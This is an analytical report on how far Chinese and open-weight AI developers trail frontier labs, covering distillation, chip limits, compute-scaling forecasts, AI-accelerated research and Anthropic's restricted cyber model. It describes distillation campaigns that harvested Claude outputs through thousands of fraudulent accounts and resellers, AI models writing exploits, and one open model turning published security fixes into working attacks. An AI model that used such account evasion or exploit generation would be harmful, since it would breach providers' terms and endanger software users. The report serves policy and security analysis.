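Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models for distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through resellers, in breach of its terms. Google has also complained that someone sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it worked, according to Fast Company Middle East.

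The middle column of the table gives Anthropic's figures. The last column is a new calculation that assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, as Epoch AI does.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion |

DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to teach several smaller models to reason. By that standard, MiniMax and Moonshot collected a lot of text, and DeepSeek collected fairly little.

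When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower that distils can start learning from a closed model almost as soon as it goes on sale, even if the developer publishes nothing about how it works.

Anthropic says that these companies' progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models, but it doesn't estimate how much. It competes with these companies, and it supports limits on chip exports, which it says distillation undermines. Its counts come from its own records, so it can tell how often the companies used Claude much better than it can tell what difference this made to their models.

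The accusation is partly about what counts as fair. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a company distills its own models. Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on text from DeepSeek's models, though it treats these only as suggestions.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold, though the evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models may be a better guide to what distillation can do. They are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

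The gains from distillation also vary by subject. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 94% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%, but 62% on a science test where R1 scored 72%. Distillation may therefore make followers look closer to the frontier on some tests than they are in general use.

The numbers of exchanges in the table don't match the companies' success very well. Z.ai's GLM-5 became the top open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in the month Anthropic made its accusation, but Z.ai was not among the companies accused. MiniMax, which had by far the most exchanges, was not in the lead. Z.ai may have distilled other companies' models or avoided detection. Even so, access to Claude seems unlikely to have been the main thing keeping open-weight models close to the frontier.

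The investment firm Sequoia Capital argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that distillation accounts for a meaningful share of Chinese developers' advantage over American open-weight developers. In early December 2026, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. Distillation probably explains only part of that difference, because Sequoia also credits Chinese laboratories with excellent researchers and strong engineering, and because the strongest American companies mostly keep their models closed.

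### A shortage of chips

The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Huawei is China's biggest designer of AI chips, and its site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity from satellite images. They used the rooftop cooling equipment to work out how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips it had installed.

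The Huawei Horinger site was running an estimated 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

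One pair of buildings is a poor basis for comparing two countries, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger. The gap looks wider in chip production. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei can't meet demand at home, and in September it shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

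But Chinese developers use foreign chips as well as Huawei's. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia's H800 chips, according to *Kimi K2.5*. Others rent foreign chips through cloud services or buy smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep preferring Western chips for training because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. Counting all makes of chip, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025 and China had 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

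American policy could also change the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export restrictions, calculates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make until 2028 or 2029. Meanwhile, DeepSeek is planning a data centre with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

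The time lag between laboratories depends on how much computing power each can use, not on national totals. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A tenfold disadvantage is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for a Chinese follower, though some may face a larger one.

### What a tenfold disadvantage should cost

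Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much of the difference between language models comes from computing power. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had an estimate of its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, corrected for guessing. They then fitted this equation:

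**ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder**

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at a score of 50%. Log-odds are useful because a model that already scores 95% has little room to improve. The period term measures how much better everyone's models became for the same amount of compute. The developer term measures each company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title, which can include good data, skilled engineers or a stronger model to learn from. The remainder covers whatever is particular to one model.

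Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Between the first period (ending in September 2023) and the last (starting in July 2024), shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

At the frontier, compute mattered most. The top score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company advantages 0.3, but GPT-4.5's relatively inefficient use of compute subtracted 1.3. Overall, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute, and conclude that no company or country is likely to keep the lead without better access to it.

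Methods mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally. Microsoft's models performed as well as a small developer's would with 60 times the compute. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th.

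DeepSeek's estimated efficiency advantage over small developers was only 2.3-fold, which is surprising for a company famous for efficiency. This estimate is probably too low. Mertens and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek V3 at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, but Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which includes the training of V3. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and the higher figure seems to count all of them. That would overstate V3's training compute about fifteenfold and make DeepSeek look less efficient than it was.

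The equation predicts that a follower with a tenfold disadvantage will score about 40% when the leader scores 60%. The leader's log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the follower's are 0.41 − 0.79 = −0.38. Given the margin of error on the 0.79, the follower's score could be anywhere from about 32% to 50%.

Shared progress would eventually bring the follower up to 60% without any more compute. The midpoints of the first and last periods are 19.5 months apart, and in that time shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5. At the same pace, a factor of ten takes about 22 months:

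19.5 × log(10) / log(7.5) ≈ 22

This number is fragile. In the full sample, all the shared progress came between the first and second periods. The same calculation gives about 11 months for major developers' large models alone and about 56 months for all their models.

### Why the real lag is shorter

Open-weight models are probably three to nine months behind the frontier, well under the 22-month estimate. Much of the difference arises because that estimate is for a follower whose compute doesn't grow. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If the leader's and the follower's compute both grow at that rate, the gap between them stays tenfold, but the follower reaches the leader's old level much sooner.

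| What the follower gains from | Time lag |
|---|---|
| Shared progress only | 22 months |
| Growth in its own compute only | 20 months |
| Both | 10 months |
| Growth in its own compute and distillation | 10 months |
| All three | 5 months |

These new calculations assume that distillation reduces the compute needed threefold, which is one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold". They probably count some distillation twice, since anything that most developers did would also appear as shared progress. But they show that Chinese developers could be only a few months behind despite a large shortage of chips, even if they are no more inventive than American ones. On private tests, where the lag is longer, growing compute and shared progress alone could be almost enough to keep them that close.

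In this calculation, shared progress halves the time lag but doesn't narrow the level gap. The leader benefits too, so whenever the leader scores 60%, a follower without distillation still scores 40%. Distillation helps only the follower, and a threefold saving from it would raise the follower's score to about 50%.

Shared progress also includes more than openly published methods. Developers work out some methods independently, hear about others in conversation or bring them from a previous job. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, yet several laboratories produced their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team also took seven months to build a rival to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, knowing only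 the outline of its design. The rival scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%.

Reasoning models are also the biggest omission from the study by Mertens and colleagues, who left out ten of them because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they included them, compute was still the largest cause of progress at the frontier, but its share was smaller. A large new idea that spreads in months would make lags shorter than data from before 2025 suggest.

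The study has other weaknesses. Most of its 809 models are variants of about 200 base models, so they provide less independent evidence than 809 separate models would. The compute figures for 16 models, including important closed ones, rely on outside estimates. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those 16 and still found that compute was the main driver at the frontier. Compute has also grown enormously since March 2025, and nobody knows whether another tenfold increase is still worth 0.79.

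### Companies choose whether to be open

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends partly on which companies release their weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published the essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By early 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, although it then said it intended to release open versions eventually. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. According to Epoch AI, Baidu became more open, releasing the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and citing DeepSeek as a reason.

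Decisions about whether to release weights can change the measured lag even if no developer's capabilities change. Suppose three open-weight developers are three, six and nine months behind the frontier. If the first stops releasing its weights, the measured lag rises from three months to six. If instead a closed developer two months behind starts releasing its weights, the lag falls to two months.

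Being behind also gives companies a reason to release their weights. A company with a second-best model will struggle to charge as much for access as the leader does, but it can win users and a reputation by giving the weights away. Once it reaches the frontier, it has a more valuable model to sell, so it has more reason to stop releasing weights. Open-weight models would then tend to trail closed ones even if releasing weights had no effect on anyone's progress.

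The effects of country and openness are also hard to separate, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A Chinese company that stopped releasing its weights would have the same chips and could still read DeepSeek's reports. Comparing Chinese developers that release their weights with similar ones that don't would help, but there are few such companies and they keep changing their release policies. AI has so far had no equivalent of the 1956 decree that opened Bell's patents to its rivals, regardless of whether Bell was ahead or wanted to share them.

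## Forecasts of who will lead in AI, and for how long

Forecasts of who will lead in AI depend on how quickly forecasters assume methods will spread from the leader to everyone else. Some expect developers on small budgets to catch up because everyone benefits from better methods. Others expect a secretive leader to pull away once AI does most of its research, and still others expect whoever has the most computing power to lead.

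### Developers on a fixed budget

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader with a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. Both start with that budget. Each year a dollar buys both of them 1.4 times as much computation, and better methods make that computation 2.8 times as effective. Only the leader also raises its spending, by a factor of 3.6 a year. The comparison uses *loss*, roughly how badly a model predicts the next token, which falls as effective compute (C) rises:

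**loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155**

Loss can't fall below 1.7, so the leader gradually runs out of room to improve while the meek developer keeps approaching the same floor. The gap in loss widens at first and then shrinks. It peaks after about 3.3 years with these numbers, or about ten years with an older estimate of how loss responds to compute.

The result depends heavily on sharing. Suppose the leader keeps all its better methods secret, and the meek developer finds none of its own and gains only from cheaper chips. By the same formula, the gap then peaks after nearly six years, at 2.7 times its peak size when everyone shares the methods. After 20 years it is still more than half its peak size, compared with 6% with sharing.

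The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro. But when they used a model's size as a rough stand-in for its training cost, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow. The first comparison measures what people can buy on a small budget. They may not be able to build an equally good model themselves, because a cheap model may be a distilled version of an expensive one.

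In a sequel titled *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that convergence also depends on how one measures ability. They prove that if the measure has a ceiling, as a percentage score does, developers always converge eventually. Without a ceiling, developers generally converge only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute). In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute no longer improves a program's results against people, but it can still help against other programs.

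The *time horizon*, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes on half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It has no ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months. The table applies their formulas to the leader and to a developer whose budget has stayed fixed since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

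| | March 2028 | March 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's time horizon | 37 hours | 14,000 hours |
| Fixed-budget developer's time horizon | 2.6 hours | 67 hours |
| Leader's success on one-hour tasks | 96% | almost 100% |
| Fixed-budget developer's success on one-hour tasks | 69% | 97% |
| Time lag | 2.3 years | 4.5 years |

By 2033 the fixed-budget developer has almost caught up on one-hour tasks, but the leader can handle tasks over 200 times as long, and the time lag between them has doubled. The claim that meek models will inherit the earth is therefore about the gap in performance on measures with a maximum score, and it can hold even if the time lag keeps growing forever.

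Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may keep some methods secret, but argue that measures with a ceiling will still converge in the long run, provided that shared progress doesn't stop completely. They may be right, but the calculation with secret methods suggests that convergence could take decades. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that their own result covers models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, as many reasoning models now do. Such models can go beyond imitating human text, so the floor in the loss formula may not limit them.

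### What a lag in months means in ability

The leader's time horizon has been growing much faster than the table assumes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. A time lag converts into a gap in task length like this:

**leader's task length / follower's task length = 2^(time lag / doubling time)**

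| Time lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 7 months | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |

The best public models have a time horizon of about 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. A follower four months behind would have a horizon of about 12.5 hours, and one seven months behind about seven hours. A follower that stays the same number of months behind can still fall further behind in what its models can do.

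The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A change of that size would put the ratio for a four-month lag between 2.0 and 2.4. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects leader and follower equally doesn't change the ratio between them.

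The meaning of a given ratio is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The conversion also assumes that followers are as many months behind on long tasks as on general tests. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration may be weaker on work that is hard to check, because the tests that show it mostly cover programming and mathematics.

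### AI that does AI research

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how a leader in AI could widen its lead. A fictional American company uses its AI models to speed up its own research and keeps the best ones to itself. Each model helps build the next, so a small lead in capability lets the company advance faster than its rivals. Secrecy matters a great deal in the scenario, and China steals one of the models to stay competitive.

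Progress was at first slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to 75%. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts only slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

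They changed their minds in November because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

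In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI has progressed 1.7 times as fast and is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in the most aggressive of their earlier forecasts, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI.

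METR's assessment covers one company, so it can't show whether that company is pulling away from others. Followers can also use AI in their research, either by paying for a closed model or by downloading an open-weight one. The table applies a 1.7-fold acceleration to the simple catch-up model, starting from the same illustrative six-month lag.

| What changes | Level gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
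| Nothing (starting case) | 0.5 | 6 months |
| AI speeds up the leader's and the follower's research equally | 0.85 | 6 months |
| AI speeds up only the leader's research | 1.2 | 8.5 months |
| AI speeds up only the leader's research, and secrecy halves the follower's rate of learning | 2.4 | 17 months |

If everyone has similar AI tools, the leader stays the same number of months ahead. It pulls further ahead if its unreleased models are much better at research than anything its rivals can get. In *AI 2027*, the leader's progress also keeps accelerating, so its rivals' lag would not settle at any of these figures.

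So far, followers seem to have accelerated too. If an open-weight developer had been four months behind Anthropic in October 2025 and kept its old pace while Anthropic moved 1.9 times as fast, it would have been almost nine months behind by December 2026. Raschka put the lag in early December 2026 at about three months, and most other recent estimates for 2026 are also below nine. But METR measured internal models, while the lag estimates use public ones, so the comparison would miss Anthropic's fastest progress if the company is holding it back.

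Anthropic evidently thinks that secrecy protects its lead. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Lifland and colleagues are less confident that secrecy will hold. They think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and maybe the model itself. A stolen model would help a follower more than a stolen method because it could also do research, but the follower would need enough chips to run it.

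Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He compares them with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the tasks their models complete inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's time horizon were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the original *AI 2027* forecast was over 110 times as long as either. This is a serious objection to using time horizons to predict when AI will take over research, but a weaker one to the November forecast, which relies more on how much Anthropic has sped up. The estimate of that speedup also comes mostly from tests with clear answers, however, so Anthropic's actual research may have sped up by less.

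Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. He thinks the acceleration so far rules out the strongest claims that this need holds research back, but a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. If a shortage does appear, a leader with brilliant AI researchers but too few chips could not pull away, and the lead would depend on computing power.

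### The view that compute decides

People who expect computing power to decide who leads in AI usually assume that methods spread to everyone fairly quickly, so competitors end up differing only in chips and money. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounts for most of the performance of frontier models, which supports this view.

At Fogelson and colleagues' growth rates, the leader's effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and its effective compute grows at the same rate, it stays about 11 months behind. If the leader keeps half its progress in methods secret, measured on a logarithmic scale, the follower's methods improve 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, and the lag grows by about 2.5 months every year. If the follower gets none of the leader's progress in methods and makes none itself, the lag grows by five months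 a year.

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier has shown no clear trend since mid-2024. If secrecy had kept followers from half of the leaders' progress in methods since then, the lag should have grown by about six months. Either followers are obtaining the methods or discovering them independently, or something else, such as distillation, has offset the effect of secrecy.

Releasing a model's weights spares followers the cost of training it, but doesn't give them the computing power to train the next one. A leader that released every model immediately would have no lead in the models people use, but it could still be the only company able to advance the frontier.

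METR's assessment raises a problem for the simplest version of this view. According to 凤凰网, METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, although the public version of the assessment leaves out the evidence. Computing power could still matter because it is also used to run experiments and the AI models that do research, and training compute doesn't include either use.

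The choice of measure also affects what export controls on chips can achieve. Fogelson and colleagues argue that controls only delay a country with fewer chips from catching up on capabilities that have a ceiling, but can preserve a lasting gap on capabilities that don't. Reliably handling routine office work might have a ceiling, while competing with a rival's AI in research might not.

### A forecast that came due

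In mid-2026, Dborin drew a straight line through the time lag of open-weight models on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been falling since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on that day.

Dborin had not really believed the prediction. Across 18 separate tests, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. In coding it had fallen from 15 months to only one or two, while on most other tests it had risen moderately. A forecast of "no change" from those tests would have missed Raschka's figure by about two months, compared with three for the straight line. (The two analyses use different tests, so this is only a rough comparison.)

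The straight line also came with no explanation of why the lag was falling. If it had continued, open-weight models would have been ahead of closed ones by January 2027, which would require their developers to do more than copy the leaders. In the simple model, if the lag falls because followers learn faster, it levels off above zero unless they can also match the leader's own research.

### What a lead earns

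Anyone forecasting who will lead in AI also has to consider whether leading will continue to cover its costs. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked each model's share of total revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models, starting four weeks after launch. A typical frontier model lost half its share within 12 weeks and three quarters within 20, and had about 4% of its initial share left after a year.

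Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the share that frontier models lost, or two thirds under another definition of the frontier. Price cuts explained almost none of the loss. Frontier models lost share fastest in programming, where their share halved in nine weeks. In role-play, halving took seven months. In translation, they didn't lose share at all, perhaps because older models were already good enough.

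These figures overstate how quickly revenue falls. The market grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, so a model that was still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less than before. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models very easily, unlike many large companies. Developers also carry capability forward from one model to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this capability loses about 40 to 50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for an individual model.

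The study measures competition from all newer models, including those from other leading laboratories, so it doesn't isolate the effect of imitation. If an open-weight model takes at least three months to match a frontier model, the frontier model has lost about half its share by then. Other frontier companies may therefore reduce the leader's returns before open-weight followers do. Arrow's argument suggests that such short-lived returns discourage investment. Zhang and colleagues do find too little investment overall, because the value buyers get from a new model beyond what they pay for it is greater than the loss to rivals.

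Financial markets provide less clear evidence about openness. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines interest rates on long-term American government bonds around 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases between late 2022 and 2025. Rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points over the 15 trading days before and after a typical closed release, and rose by about the same amount around a typical open-weight release. Together, the two kinds of release had almost no effect.

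Björkegren doesn't settle what caused the rise around open-weight releases. Investors may expect open-weight models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to make more companies borrow money to build their own systems. The response didn't seem to depend on how close a model was to the frontier, or on whether an open-weight model was Chinese, so the results don't show that investors were reacting to a smaller lead. The rise was sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend, and other news may have coincided with the releases. Share prices of American AI companies would show more directly how investors value a lead, but their movements were too noisy to support a conclusion.

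### How to tell which view is right

A growing gap in task length would not show which of the three views is right, because faster progress widens the gap even if the lag stays constant. Training a new model on the same small budget every year would give more useful evidence. If these models' scores on fixed tests kept getting closer to those of the best models, that would support the view that shared progress lets small developers catch up. If their scores stopped improving while the leaders' kept rising, the leaders would probably be keeping the important methods secret.

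Testing whether AI research lets a leader pull away would require repeating METR's assessment at several companies, including followers. In that scenario, the leader's internal models would improve much faster than its rivals', even if all the companies had similar computing power. That scenario would look much less likely if a follower using older or downloadable models had sped up about as much as Anthropic.

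A sudden change in the supply of chips would be a good test of the compute view. On that view, if the United States allowed large sales to China, Chinese developers should start to catch up once they had trained new models, even if publishing habits stayed the same. If they got the chips and the lag barely changed, the leaders' advantage would have to lie in their methods, their people or the AI they use for research.

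## Claude Mythos Preview and the head start for cyber defenders

An AI developer in the lead knows what its rivals will soon be able to do. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use its lead to make software safer. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (programs that use those flaws). Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers could use them.

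Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon and feared that some would not release their models safely. Anthropic also did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block dangerous requests.

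The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, across over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Withholding the model could do little to slow rival laboratories' research. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that the model's hacking skill came from the same general improvements that every other leading laboratory was pursuing, not from special training. Rivals therefore had no secret method to discover. The restriction did make it harder for them to train on the model's answers, and it kept the model away from criminals.

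### How long the head start would last

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. It is similar to the forward-looking gap for a single capability, but it doesn't necessarily end when the nearest rival catches up. If that rival also restricts its model, criminals still can't use the capability and defenders still have time to adapt.

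Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that open-weight models would need "something like six months" to catch up at finding bugs. Ransomware gangs, which lock up an organisation's data and demand payment, could then find and use flaws cheaply without leaving traces for the police. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

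Stamos was unsure whether any buffer would be long enough. In his optimistic case, AI has moved one step beyond human ability, and the pool of flaws to find and fix is huge but finite. In his pessimistic case, every new model finds kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined, so the work never ends.

Others thought the restriction hardly mattered. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that open-weight models were improving too fast for anyone to confine these abilities to well-meaning users. That is a good argument against relying on the restriction permanently, but a delay of a few months could still be valuable if defenders used it well.

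### Finding flaws faster than people could fix them

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

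The partners' totals are mostly their own counts. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and outside security firms checked a large sample of those results. The table tracks the vulnerabilities that the model itself rated high or critical.

| Open-source vulnerabilities by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
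| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Turned out to be real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked.)

About 91% of the checked findings were real, although the model often overrated their severity. The bottleneck was human work, because someone had to reproduce each flaw, write a report and design a patch. This took two weeks on average for a serious bug. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. They patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model.

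The number of patches was also low because little time had passed. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainers 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. For a flaw reported on 22 May, that period ended on 20 August, so even a six-month buffer left time for little more than one round of finding and fixing. At the pace of the first 45 days, maintainers would have patched about 240 serious flaws by the end of August. Anthropic estimated that its scans had already found nearly 3,900 real ones. It expected the pace to rise, but patching them all by then would have required a far larger increase.

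Open-source developers often publish a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to work out what the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who find and fix more flaws therefore give attackers more fixes to exploit, unless they also deliver updates faster.

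### How fast others arrived

OpenAI released a comparable closed model, GPT-5.5, within weeks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the biggest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. By late June, a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was outperforming Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

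Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was therefore very short. But OpenAI also makes organisations register to use its most capable hacking models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes, so OpenAI catching up didn't end the defenders' head start.

Open-weight models took longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in the summer, estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

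AISI tested the models in two ways. It gave them 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, that each tested a particular skill, and allowed five attempts at each task. It then compared the models' release dates with those of closed models that had similar success rates. It also placed the models in *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts at it.

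| Open-weight model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | over 7 months |

The last figure is an inference. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and even then was not among the best closed models for hacking.

Small weaknesses add up over a long attack. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 32 steps in a row 72% of the time, compared with 38% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time. This explains a wide gap in scores but not a longer lag in months, because an older closed model with the same reliability per step would do just as badly.

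The longer lag suggests that GLM-5.2 lacked something that the short tasks don't require, such as the ability to follow a plan over many steps. AISI says it can't tell whether the models stalled for this reason or because a particular step was too hard. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which fits either explanation. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. The ranges also have no active defenders, so a model that does well on them might still fail against a well-protected company.

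Other estimates are similar. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long.

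In October, Epoch AI made its own estimate with a cybersecurity version of its capabilities index. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

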